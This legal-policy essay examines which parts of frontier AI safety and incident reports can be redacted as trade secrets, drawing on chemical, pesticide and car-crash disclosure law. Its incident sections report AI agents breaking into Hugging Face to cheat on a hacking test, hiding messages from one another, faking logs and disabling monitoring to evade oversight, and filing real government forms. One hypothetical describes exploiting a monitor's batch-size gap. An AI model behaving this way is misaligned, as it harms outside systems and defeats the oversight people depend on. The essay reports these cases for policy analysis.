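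Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents used inside the companies (the subject of line 4). METR stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information from any of the four was important to its conclusions. Four competitors could therefore contribute to a published assessment while withholding little that the evaluator considered essential.

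In the August 2026 report, Anthropic redacted one incident in full. No outside body reviewed that decision, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested a review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, explains that the company's policy requires independent review of a "significantly redacted" report only when the model is also "highly capable", which is a very high bar.

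Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft for omissions and excessive redaction. The review took 24 minutes. Anthropic published the result, including the criticism that the missing incident was among the most informative about the model's alignment and could have been included in abstracted form. The Next Web reports that the company called the criticisms fair. A review by the developer's own model is not independent, and the published text acknowledged the conflict of interest, but the review still disagreed with the company's decision to redact.

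### The training schedule

The training schedule in line 5 has the best claim of the four to trade secret status. The federal definition includes plans, a rival could use the schedule to time its own release, and nobody can discover it by testing a model. Anthropic's scaling policy gives training methods as an example of what the company will redact from its risk reports, and METR accepted the removal of details about the company's internal research. A training schedule is similar to both kinds of information.

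The main objection to treating a training schedule as a trade secret is that it soon goes out of date. Once the model is released, any claim would have to rest on what the old dates reveal about the next model. If an executive has already told investors when the training will finish, the developer can't redact that date. The claim is harder to make in New York, where a court could find that a plan to train one model in a particular quarter is too short-lived to qualify under the Restatement's narrower definition.

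Outside New York, a current and unpublished schedule should usually qualify as a trade secret, and the public loses little if the developer redacts it, unless a safety claim depends on the timing. An assessment of today's model may not apply to one that finishes training next month. Anthropic dealt with this in February by listing changes that would cast doubt on its assessment of sabotage risk, including a new model whose initial training brought gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in computing. Readers could tell what kind of model would make the assessment out of date without rivals learning when Anthropic planned to train it.

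## Incident facts

Line 6 of the sample report records that on 3 March an agent left its test environment and entered another company's server. Line 7 gives the cause, a flaw in the monitoring software. The 1939 Restatement's rule about short-lived information, which weakens the claim to the training schedule in New York, is a bigger obstacle for these two lines because both concern a single event.

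### The single-events rule

Under comment b to section 757 of the Restatement, a trade secret is a process or device that a business has for "continuous use" in its operations. The comment excludes information about "single or ephemeral events in the conduct of the business", such as the amount of a secret bid, the salaries of certain employees, or the date fixed for bringing out a new model.

Line 6 fits the exclusion well, because a developer has no continuing business use for the fact that an agent escaped on 3 March. Line 7 fits less well, because engineers could apply the lesson to every monitoring system they build afterwards.

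The 1939 Restatement did give one-off information some protection. Section 759 made a competitor liable for obtaining it by improper means, such as bribing an employee. But that section covers "other secret information in a business", and trade secrets are the only commercial reason for redaction that New York's rule mentions. A New York developer could therefore have a good case against a spy who stole line 6 but no right to redact it.

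The Uniform Act's drafters dropped the requirement of continuous use to protect owners who had not yet had the opportunity or means to use a secret. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995) also omits the requirement. It covers any information that "can be used" in a business and is valuable and secret enough to give an economic advantage over others.

In California, Illinois and the federal courts, describing a single event doesn't by itself disqualify line 6 as a trade secret. A secret bid could qualify until the customer opens it, because a rival who knew the figure could undercut it. But the bid is valuable only while the contract is still open, and the event in line 6 is already over. The old exclusion therefore still matters in practice, because the developer has to name something a rival could do with the fact now.

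### When the victim knows

Line 6 also has a secrecy problem because the server belongs to someone else. The breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shows that a developer may have little control over whether such a fact stays secret.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how an intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the company's data processing, then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face reconstructed this from a log of more than 17,000 events and reported the intrusion to the police. It knew that a system of autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but not which model the agents used.

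Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had been taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI said the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and broke in to cheat, in one case by combining stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws.

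Hugging Face owed OpenAI no duty of silence. It had learned the facts from its own logs, which is a proper means of discovery, so OpenAI could not have used trade secret law to stop the publication. Hugging Face may even have known first. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI's position is that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. (Both could be true if the security team saw something odd without realizing what it was.)

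A victim's knowledge doesn't automatically end secrecy. Two companies can hold the same trade secret if each discovers it independently and keeps it quiet, so a developer could argue that line 6 is still secret as long as the victim says nothing. But relying on the goodwill of a company it has just harmed is weak evidence that the developer made reasonable efforts to protect the secret. Offering the victim a settlement with a confidentiality clause would help with secrecy, but it wouldn't make the fact any more useful to a competitor.

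The victim may not know whose agent was involved. For five days, this was the main fact missing from the public account, and it could have told rivals that OpenAI had models able to find and combine unknown flaws. If the model is unreleased, a court might find that this information has more than trivial value. But the developer would have to separate that value from the much larger value of avoiding blame, and the secrecy could end as soon as the victim's investigators traced the agents.

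### What came out later, and what didn't

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and that the agents had reached other outside systems. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they found that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

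OpenAI limited the investigators to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. These limits kept them from learning facts such as who saw a warning and what they did about it. Such facts would matter a great deal in a lawsuit, but it is hard to see what a competitor could build with them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. If the argument from *Monsanto* is right, a fact's value to a plaintiff does not support a trade secret claim, because the plaintiff is not using it to compete.

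None of this came out through California's incident-reporting rules. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". According to Mission Local, this is because the act covers a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation.

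Nobody seems to have died or been hurt, so deception was the only plausible ground for a report. The officials' conclusion on that ground is open to question, because the act excludes deception only in a test designed to elicit it, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking. If agents faked their logs to fool OpenAI's monitoring, that looks like the behaviour the legislators had in mind, although the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The finding about the logs became public only after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about it.

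Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the act. OpenAI also notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The policy brief notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. With so many possible sources, a developer can't safely assume that an event outside its own systems will stay secret.

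### The visa applications

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted a US government form on a live website. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy, which failed to load. The model then found the real form on the State Department's site and filed it there.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) mentions a sensitive form on a real website but doesn't name the organizations involved. Anthropic wrote that the organizations had asked not to be named and that naming them could expose vulnerabilities in their systems. It gave less detail about each case for the same reasons. It had already briefed the White House and notified each agency.

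Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that, according to a State Department official, the model submitted 19 applications for non-immigrant visas in August and one in May. The department processed none of them, and nobody had hacked its systems. Philadelphia police also revealed that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

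Anthropic left out the names to protect the agencies, so it would have been odd for the company to claim them as its trade secret. The agencies could also waive that protection, as the State Department in effect did by talking to reporters. Unlike an outside evaluator under contract, an agency that receives an unwanted form hasn't promised the developer anything.

A model tested on a copy of a real website may go looking for the original when the copy fails. This may be a small lesson for competitors that run such tests, and it is more useful to them than the date or the number of forms. But Anthropic's disclosure and the press coverage have made it available to every competitor.

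The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that companies must disclose such incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". It told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the public and the affected organizations. Curi and colleagues note that the task force didn't say how it would enforce this. If Congress or an agency made this demand a binding rule, developers would need to know whether it exempted trade secrets.

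### Incidents known only inside the company

If the agent in line 6 had entered another server belonging to the developer, there would be no victim to publish the facts and no agency with a record of them. If the developer told only the staff who needed to know, the facts would easily satisfy the secrecy and reasonable-efforts parts of the trade secret definition.

There are probably more such incidents than the public hears about. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the court may never rule on SB 53's redaction rule. Johnson (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI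 over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

A company may be the first to discover an incident, even one that affects outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude had broken into real systems. The search found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The company then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had held the evidence of the fourth incident for seven months before anyone there knew what it showed. Once it notified the affected organization, it could no longer assume that it alone knew.

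Secrecy alone doesn't give an internal incident competitive value. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. If so, rivals already know from their own tests that agents sometimes escape. Reading that another escaped on 3 March would give them no reason to change anything.

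A full set of incident records could well be a trade secret as a compilation, even though few of the records would qualify alone. If OpenAI kept a table of all 80 incidents with the task, the model, the training stage and how each agent got out, a rival could learn from it which kinds of training tend to produce escapes. The total number of incidents wouldn't reveal these patterns, so OpenAI couldn't redact the total on that basis.

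Line 6 is therefore not a trade secret. In New York it probably doesn't qualify because it describes a single event. Elsewhere it doesn't qualify because it lacks competitive value, and once the victim speaks publicly, it is no longer secret either. The developer would have its strongest claim if the incident revealed an ability its rivals didn't know was possible, in a model they couldn't test. But then it would be claiming the ability as the secret, and it could often publish the date and the harm without describing how the agent got in.

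### Car crashes

The best precedent for developers comes from a dispute over Tesla's crash reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which need a human to supervise them, or automated driving systems. The reports include a narrative of each crash, and Tesla has claimed that its narratives are confidential.

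The Washington Post sued NHTSA to obtain records of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems. According to CBT News, Tesla argued that competitors could use the hardware and software versions in the records to assess how well its systems perform. NHTSA defended the secrecy in court alongside Tesla.

A federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled partly in Tesla's favour. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the judge found the crash narratives and version data confidential because disclosing them would cause competitive harm. The judge was not convinced that NHTSA had shown such harm from releasing data on the conditions Tesla designed the system for.

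The question of harm came up even though the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled in *Argus Leader* that information can be "confidential" without a showing of competitive harm. It probably came up because a 2016 amendment to FOIA generally bars an agency from withholding a record unless it can foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects.

A developer could reasonably cite the ruling as evidence that a plain account of an accident can help rivals. A long series of crash narratives, matched to software versions, might show a competitor which situations Tesla's system handles badly and which updates solved the problem. But Line 6 is a single sentence that doesn't mention a version. The judge also applied the exemption for confidential information, which has no equivalent in SB 53.

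Companies that ask NHTSA for confidentiality don't usually have to choose between claiming a trade secret and claiming confidential commercial or financial information. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter about data on eight reported incidents, relies on Exemption 4, which covers both. NHTSA could grant such a request without deciding that the data are trade secrets.

Tesla later gave up part of its claim. In May 2026 it removed the redactions from all 17 crash narratives for its robotaxis, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. It had been the only operator of fully automated cars to redact every narrative. Electrek found that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, although a few were concerning. A company that voluntarily publishes such accounts will have trouble arguing that similar ones must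 stay secret, unless it can point to a difference between them.

Tesla has not done the same for driver assistance. Electrek found that, as of about September, Tesla was still redacting the narratives in virtually all of those reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. The other manufacturers' openness makes it hard to believe that crash narratives are inherently sensitive. Tesla could still have something to protect, since Electrek believes that drivers have covered more miles with its systems than with any other company's, so its narratives may contain more for rivals to learn from.

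Some of the most important facts reach the public despite the redactions. In May, a Tesla Model 3 crashed at 104 mph in Clute, Texas, and killed its driver. Police and journalists described the crash but did not report that the driver-assistance system was on. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* then reported that Tesla had listed the system as "verified engaged" in its filing with NHTSA. As with the agent that entered the server in line 6, outsiders may know all about the damage and still depend on the company to tell them that its system was involved.

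### The cause

Developers have a better claim to secrecy over the cause of an incident than over what happened. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, but it couldn't see why OpenAI's monitoring had failed to stop them. The people who know the cause are more likely to be employees or contractors with a duty of confidence. For example, all four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner could know what went wrong without ending Anthropic's secrecy if its contract required confidentiality.

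Line 7 as written gives only the general cause, and companies publish causes at that level. Anthropic explained that a misconfiguration had connected its models to the open internet after they had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Hugging Face named the two weaknesses in its data processing after fixing them. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A competitor would learn at least as much from that statement as from line 7.

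A more detailed cause could be valuable. Suppose line 7 also described how the software checked an agent's commands in batches and skipped any batch above a certain size, and how the agent had learned to produce oversized batches. A rival with a similar system could use this negative information to fix the same mistake without suffering an incident of its own, and could also learn how the developer's monitoring works. If rivals didn't know the information and couldn't easily find it out, it should qualify as a trade secret in California. Even if it didn't, the developer might have a security reason to withhold it.

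In New York, the developer would have to show that the single-events rule doesn't bar its claim. It could argue that only the escape was a single event, and that the flaw is a lasting lesson in monitor design that its engineers use every day. That seems right to the extent that the lesson applies to the current software. The argument is much weaker if the developer has scrapped the whole system and uses nothing it learned from the failure.

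The sentence in line 7 is not a trade secret, because a rival couldn't identify the flaw from the phrase "a flaw in the monitoring software". The longer explanation can be a trade secret, and the developer's claim is strongest for the parts that describe how the software selects what to check.

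## Separating findings from methods

The danger finding in line 1 and the agent's escape in line 6 probably aren't trade secrets, while the passages more likely to qualify describe how a developer trains or monitors its models. This suggests a simple rule that trade secrets can cover methods but not findings. Hrdy's distinction between a plane's design and the fact that the plane is unsafe is close to this rule.

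The rule that methods are trade secrets and findings are not usually gives the right answer, but the legal definition of a trade secret covers information of any kind. A list of scores is a finding, and it should qualify if a rival could use it to work out which stage of training to copy. Many methods fail to qualify because the whole industry already uses them. Whether something is a method is therefore only an indication of what a rival could do with it.

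### The questions and the fix

Line 3 covers the test questions and the prompting setup. Good questions about weapon-making are expensive because a company has to pay scientists to write them and check the answers. A rival that obtained them could avoid that expense and might also train its own model on them. A rival can't recover the questions by using the released model. The prompting setup has a different value, since a technique that gets the best performance out of a model in a test may also improve a product.

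Some of the developer's reasons for secrecy wouldn't help its trade secret claim. If the test questions became public, they would probably end up in training data, and a high score might then show only that a model had seen the answers. That is a good reason to keep the questions private, but doing so for that reason doesn't give the developer an advantage over competitors, just as keeping a password private doesn't. The developer should rely on the fact that a rival who obtained the questions would save the cost of developing its own.

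A trade secret claim fails for questions from a public test and for well-known prompting techniques, such as letting the model try ten times and keeping the best answer. If an outside laboratory wrote the questions and sells them to several developers, any trade secret may belong to the laboratory. Otherwise, line 3 should usually qualify. New York's older definition is not a major obstacle, because a developer that runs the same test on successive models is using it continuously.

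Line 8, the engineering fix, should usually qualify too. Suppose the monitoring software skipped large batches of commands, and engineers spent two months finding a way to check them without slowing the agents down. A rival with the same problem would save those two months by reading line 8. Outsiders couldn't learn the fix by inspecting the software, because it runs only inside the company.

But if the engineers just raised the size limit, anyone who heard about the cause would think of that fix within minutes, so the fix would stay secret only as long as the cause did. A developer can also lose the secret if the flaw was in open-source software and it contributed the fix to the public code, where every competitor can read it.

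### When a finding gives its method away

Suppose the private test in line 2 has 200 questions. A rival that reads "71%" can work out that the model answered 142 correctly, but not what the questions were. The developer could add that the questions cover five stages of laboratory work, that three biologists graded the answers, and that human experts averaged 60%. These details would help readers interpret the score without letting a rival reconstruct the test. Here the developer can publish the finding without revealing the method, so the secrecy of line 3 gives it no reason to redact line 2.

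Now suppose the developer also reports how the score rose as its testers improved the setup:

- 44% when they simply asked the question;
- 46% when they added web search;
- 47% when they also allowed ten attempts;
- 71% when a second copy of the model also criticized each draft.

The list contains only evaluation results, but a rival can learn the technique from it. The critic added 24 of the 27 points, and the other two steps added little. The rival doesn't have the exact prompts, but it knows what to build and what to skip, which may be most of the work. If competitors didn't already know this, the list has a good claim to be a trade secret.

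Removing the whole list would hide how much the danger depends on the user's skill, which the public needs to know. Performance rises from 44% to 71% with skilled use, and a novice who just types in a question gets the lower figure. The developer could publish the first and last figures and say that the higher one required a more elaborate setup. That would disclose the size of the gap without showing rivals how to close it.

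### Chemicals and pesticides

Congress has had to separate safety findings from trade secrets since the 1970s. Section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (15 U.S.C. § 2613) generally forbids the EPA to disclose confidential business information it receives under the act. Section 14(b) removes this protection from "any health and safety study" of a chemical that is on the market or subject to the act's testing or notification requirements. However, it doesn't let the agency release information that would reveal the "processes used in the manufacturing or processing" of the chemical. For example, section 14 wouldn't stop the EPA from releasing a study that shows such a chemical damages nerves, as long as the release didn't reveal how the company makes it.

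O'Reilly (2000), in *Seeking a Truce in the Environmental Information Wars*, traces this division to political bargaining. Congress had already made public the data on what factories release into air and water. It treated safety studies as another "endpoint" the public should be able to see, and left most other business information under the usual rules of commercial secrecy.

The chemical's name was hard to classify. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Age of Greed* describes a hypothetical chemical company that learns its additive for plastic utensils causes severe neurological damage in rats. The company submits the study but replaces the additive's name with a generic one, so readers learn that something is toxic but not what it is.

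In 2010 the EPA announced that it would crack down on such claims. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, objected that chemical identities were among companies' most valuable intellectual property, and an article in Chemical Regulation Reporter (2012) urged the agency to reconsider. Earthjustice (2012), an environmental law organization, replied that Congress had already decided the matter. It read the statute as protecting information from a safety study only if the information reveals a process or the proportions of a mixture. The statute now mentions molecular structures as information that might disclose a process. The question is then whether a chemist could work out the process from the structure, much as a rival might work out a prompting technique from a list of scores.

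The name of a released AI model isn't secret, so developers are unlikely to have exactly this dispute. But a score without any description of the test, like a study of an unnamed chemical, leaves out information readers need to interpret it.

FIFRA, the pesticide law at issue in *Monsanto*, makes more information public. Section 10(d), codified under the heading "Protection of trade secrets and other information," makes public all information on the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance of any test or experiment" on a registered pesticide. The exceptions cover manufacturing and quality control processes, the identity and quantity of inert ingredients that the maker deliberately adds, and the details of methods for measuring those ingredients. The EPA can disclose even these if it determines that doing so is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment.

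The word "methodology" in FIFRA weakens the argument that the law keeps methods secret, because Congress made the methods of testing a pesticide public while protecting the methods of manufacturing it. Under a rule copied from FIFRA, line 3 would be public. Line 8 could remain secret, because a repair to monitoring software is fairly similar to a quality control process, which FIFRA also protects.

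People who wanted the pesticide data had good reason to ask for more than results. In the mid-1970s, federal investigators found fraudulent research practices at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, the country's largest private pesticide-testing laboratory (Safir and Davis, 1982, *Disclosure of Pesticide Safety Data*). In 1982 a union federation and an environmental group complained that some 200 pesticides registered on the basis of the laboratory's studies were still in use, and that the public couldn't see the studies.

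The industry proposed a public reading room where manufacturers could supply summaries instead of raw data. Unions and environmental groups opposed it, and critics argued that people needed the full data to check the manufacturers' claims. The proposal failed. The critics had a point, since a summary can be convincing even when the study behind it is fabricated.

### Hazards without ingredients

Workplace law lets companies hide a chemical's identity but not its dangers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires safety data sheets for hazardous chemicals. Under 29 CFR 1910.1200(i), as reproduced by the chemical-safety website ILPI, a company may leave a trade secret identity off the sheet only if it discloses the "properties and effects of the hazardous chemical". Workers can therefore learn that a chemical burns skin without knowing exactly what it is. If a clinician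 needs the identity in a medical emergency, the company must supply it immediately. The sheet must also give exposure limits despite a trade secret claim, according to OSHA's interpretive letter *Criteria for trade secret status* (2001).

Leaving a chemical's name off a workplace safety sheet does less harm than leaving it out of a Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) study, because workers can match the sheet to the product they are using. Someone who reads a study of an unnamed chemical cannot tell whether it is in a product they use at home. Similarly, users of an AI model do not need to know how it was built if they know which model a warning concerns.

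In 2024 OSHA added a rule that would suit the figures in line 2. A company that claims an ingredient's exact concentration as a trade secret must instead give the narrowest of 13 prescribed ranges that fits. On that scale, the new model's 71% could become "60% to 80%" and its predecessor's 38% would become "15% to 40%". Readers would see a clear improvement, but a rival would know only that the gain was between 20 and 65 percentage points.

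A range can also obscure the most important fact, which is whether the model crossed the developer's danger threshold. If the threshold was 70%, readers couldn't tell from a reported result of "60% to 80%". A rule for AI would need to require the developer to state separately whether the model crossed the threshold.

### Emissions and the data behind them

Under California's *Government Code section 7924.510*, all air pollution emission data are public records, "including those emission data that constitute trade secrets". But the data a company uses to calculate its emissions can stay secret if they are trade secrets.

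The difference between findings and methods mattered in *Masonite Corp. v. County of Mendocino Air Quality Management Dist.* (1996), a California Court of Appeal case. Masonite had filed emissions reports and health risk assessments with the local air district, and a residents' group asked for the unredacted versions. They disagreed about "emission factors", the average pounds of a pollutant that a factory emits per unit of production. The residents called such a factor the "quintessential description" of pollution. The court held that it could be a trade secret, because the regulations listed it among the data used for calculation and because it indirectly revealed how much the factory produced.

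Suppose a factory is publicly known to emit 50,000 pounds of a pollutant a year. A competitor who learns that its emission factor is half a pound per panel can divide the first number by the second and work out that the factory makes 100,000 panels a year.

AI incident reports could create the same problem. If a developer reports 12 escapes in a quarter and says that agents escape about three times in every million runs, a rival can work out that the company ran its agents about four million times. That would reveal a good deal about how heavily the company relies on them. The public needs the total to know what has happened, and the rate to help predict what will happen as use grows. The developer could publish the exact total and give the rate as "between one and five per million", so that a rival could infer only that there were between 2.4 million and 12 million runs.

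The trial judge in *Masonite* had ordered disclosure of the emission factors after weighing the public's need for them against the company's interest. The appeals court reversed because it thought the legislature had already decided how to balance the two. Masonite still lost protection for items that it had left unmarked anywhere in its original reports, even by mistake. A frontier developer that redacts a training detail in one chapter but overlooks it in another would probably lose protection for that detail too.

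The wording of the emissions law also weakens the view that findings can never be trade secrets. The law opens emission data to the public, "including" data that are trade secrets, and California's legislators wouldn't have needed to add that if findings never qualified. SB 53 has no similar override. The attorney general could reply that "including" only removes doubt, but the more natural reading is that safety findings sometimes qualify, and that legislators have to override that protection explicitly when they want the findings published.

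### The glyphosate studies

In *Tweedale v EFSA* (2019), the EU General Court dealt with an agency that had released the results of safety tests and withheld the methods. Anthony Tweedale had asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for two studies in which laboratories gave pregnant rabbits high doses of glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. Regulators used the studies to identify 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day as a dose with no observed harm, then divided it by a safety factor of 100 to get an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram for people.

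EFSA eventually gave Tweedale the raw data and findings. It withheld the materials and methods sections, which it described as "scientific know-how", and the study protocols. EFSA argued that outsiders could check its assessment with what it had released.

The court annulled the refusal. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information that "relates to emissions into the environment", so an agency can't withhold such information to protect commercial interests. The court held that this presumption covers information about the effects of emissions, and that the public must be able to check whether regulators assessed them correctly.

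In a companion case, Heidi Hautala and other applicants wanted the methods and results of 12 cancer studies on rats and mice. The International Agency for Research on Cancer and EFSA had reached different conclusions about glyphosate. The EU General Court noted that the parties agreed the difference came from unpublished studies that the cancer agency hadn't been able to examine. EFSA lost that case too, according to the press release in the European Ombudsman's *Judgments of the General Court* (2019).

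These judgments don't apply to AI models. Farmers release glyphosate into the environment whenever they use it, and the judges distinguished this from hypothetical emissions. A model's score on a biology test isn't an emission. But the court's concern about being able to check results applies to any safety test. A scientist could recalculate the daily intake from the raw data, but would need the methods to find out whether the laboratory had designed the experiment badly.

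### The fear of copying

Manufacturers objected to disclosure mainly because rivals might copy their data. McGarity and Shapiro (1980), in *The Trade Secret Status of Health and Safety Testing Information*, took that fear seriously but still argued for publishing the tests. As the Cato Institute's *Trade Secrets and Disclosure* summarizes their argument, publication would let outside scientists check the agencies' work and help consumers decide which risks to accept. It would also give researchers findings to build on and keep companies from repeating tests, which can be dangerous when the subjects are human.

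The main drawback was a weaker incentive to do research. A company might spend millions on safety studies, only for a competitor to use them to get approval for a chemically identical product. Secrecy could be the only protection for a manufacturer without a patent, and even a manufacturer with one might lose years of patent protection while waiting for approval.

McGarity and Shapiro concluded that full disclosure would be better than full secrecy, because patents and other barriers already gave manufacturers considerable protection and the industry hadn't shown that it needed more. They also saw options between those extremes. Congress could make rivals pay for using the data, although officials would then have to decide what each study was worth and divide the cost among several users. McGarity and Shapiro favored publishing everything and giving the original company lead time, during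 which the agency would refuse to rely on that company's data when considering a competitor's product. Manufacturers would have to prove how much time they needed.

The idea works because a toxicity report is valuable to competitors mainly as part of an application, and the agency, which controls the applications, can let them read the report without letting them use it.

This kind of copying is less of a threat to AI developers because the American state laws don't require anyone to approve a model before its release. A rival also can't use the 71% in line 2 to show that its own, different model is safe. The strongest commercial argument for keeping pesticide results secret therefore mostly doesn't apply to AI results. That could change if a future law required approval and let one developer rely on another's tests, for example because both had built on the same underlying model.

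Safir and Davis describe another fear in the pesticide industry, that competitors would gain insight into a company's research directions or techniques. This fear applies much better to AI. Lead time at an agency wouldn't prevent competitors from gaining that kind of insight, because an official who can refuse to count a borrowed study still can't stop a rival's engineers from trying a prompting technique they read about.

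AI tests are also more useful for building the product than pesticide tests are. A developer can train a model on test questions, but knowing how a laboratory dosed its rabbits doesn't help anyone make a better weedkiller. Publishing the questions can spoil the test for later models, which may have been trained on them, whereas publishing a rabbit study doesn't affect the test for the next pesticide. Questions about making weapons may also be dangerous in themselves. McGarity and Shapiro's case for publishing all testing data therefore supports publishing AI results more strongly than it supports publishing the questions behind them.

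### A rule for frontier AI

A legislature could adapt these older laws by requiring developers to publish evaluation results, the conclusions of risk assessments and the main reasons for them, and the basic facts of incidents, including their general cause, even if this information is a trade secret. Developers could withhold information that discloses how they train, monitor or repair their models. Lines 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 would then be public, and lines 5 and 8 could stay secret. TSCA also allows the EPA to release a "general description" of a manufacturing process. A similar clause could require developers to publish a sentence about line 8, so that other companies at least know a fix exists.

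Line 3 needs separate treatment because neither older approach fits it. FIFRA's approach would disclose the whole test, including dangerous questions, and protecting every method would leave readers with a number they couldn't interpret. The developer should have to describe the skills it tested, the number of questions, the grading, the comparison with humans and how hard its testers tried to get the model's best performance. It could show the questions to an independent reviewer in confidence.

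Lyndon, in *Secrecy and Access in an Innovation Intensive Economy*, proposes a similar structure for environmental, health and safety information generally. Disclosure would be the rule, with narrow exceptions for new innovations and a fixed time limit on secrecy. She is wary of letting officials balance interests case by case, because that tends to favour the side whose interest is more immediate and better funded, usually the company.

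Her time limit would be useful for AI, but it would have to be short. TSCA protects many kinds of confidential information for renewable ten-year periods and sets no fixed limit for manufacturing processes. Ten years would outlast many generations of AI models. A prompting technique might reasonably stay secret for a year or two, but delaying a danger finding would defeat the purpose of disclosing it, because it is most useful on the day the model is released.

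Legislators would also have to decide whether to include models that a company uses only internally. FIFRA's disclosure rule covers pesticides that are or were registered. TSCA's rule covers some chemicals that aren't on the market, if the act requires testing or notification. California already requires large developers to report on catastrophic risk from internal use, so it could follow TSCA and open those findings to disclosure. But findings about internal models are the most likely to reveal something rivals couldn't discover for themselves, so the developer would have a stronger objection to disclosure than it has for a released model.

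People would disagree about when a finding "discloses" a method, however carefully legislators wrote the exception, because almost any result gives an expert some hint about how the developer got it. A workable standard might be whether reading the finding would let a competent engineer at a rival company reproduce the technique substantially sooner. The four-step list of scores would probably meet that standard, as would an account of the monitoring flaw that made the fix obvious, but the 71% figure alone would not.

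The standard is least helpful when a method is evidence for a finding. Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals, for example, relied partly on the model's similarity to an earlier one. TSCA lets a company keep protected information secret even when it is mixed with unprotected information, which works if the two can be separated. But cutting the training details from Anthropic's argument would also remove some of the evidence for its conclusion. In such cases, legislators would have to either make the developer publish a real trade secret or let the public rely on a reviewer who has read it.

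## What the law allows when a finding is a trade secret

A developer that proves its four-step list of scores is a trade secret can redact the list from an SB 53 report, but only because California's legislature chose to allow it. The legislature could repeal that permission, and the US Constitution would then determine whether the state had to pay developers for what it made them publish, and perhaps whether it could order publication at all. An employee who reports a danger or a judge who refuses to seal a document can also reveal a secret, and the law excuses some of these disclosures.

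### What a company could expect

Under the Fifth Amendment's takings clause, the government must pay for a trade secret that it takes. In *Monsanto*, whether publication was a taking depended largely on whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy when it submitted its data. Congress had changed the pesticide law twice, so the justices gave a separate answer for each version:

- Data from before 22 October 1972: the statute had no rule on disclosure. Monsanto may have hoped that the agency would keep the data private, but nobody had promised that, so publication would not be a taking. (Justice O'Connor dissented on this point.)
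- Data from then until 30 September 1978: companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the statute barred the agency from publishing them. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, so breaking it could be a taking.
- Data from 1 October 1978 onward: the amended statute told companies what the agency could publish. A company that submitted data anyway, in exchange for permission to sell its pesticide, had no reason to expect secrecy.

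Monsanto still couldn't stop the agency from publishing the data from the 1970s. The justices threw out the trial judge's ban on disclosure because the company could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards. If a finding shows only that a model is dangerous, the compensation might be small, since footnote 15 excludes sales lost because customers are frightened.

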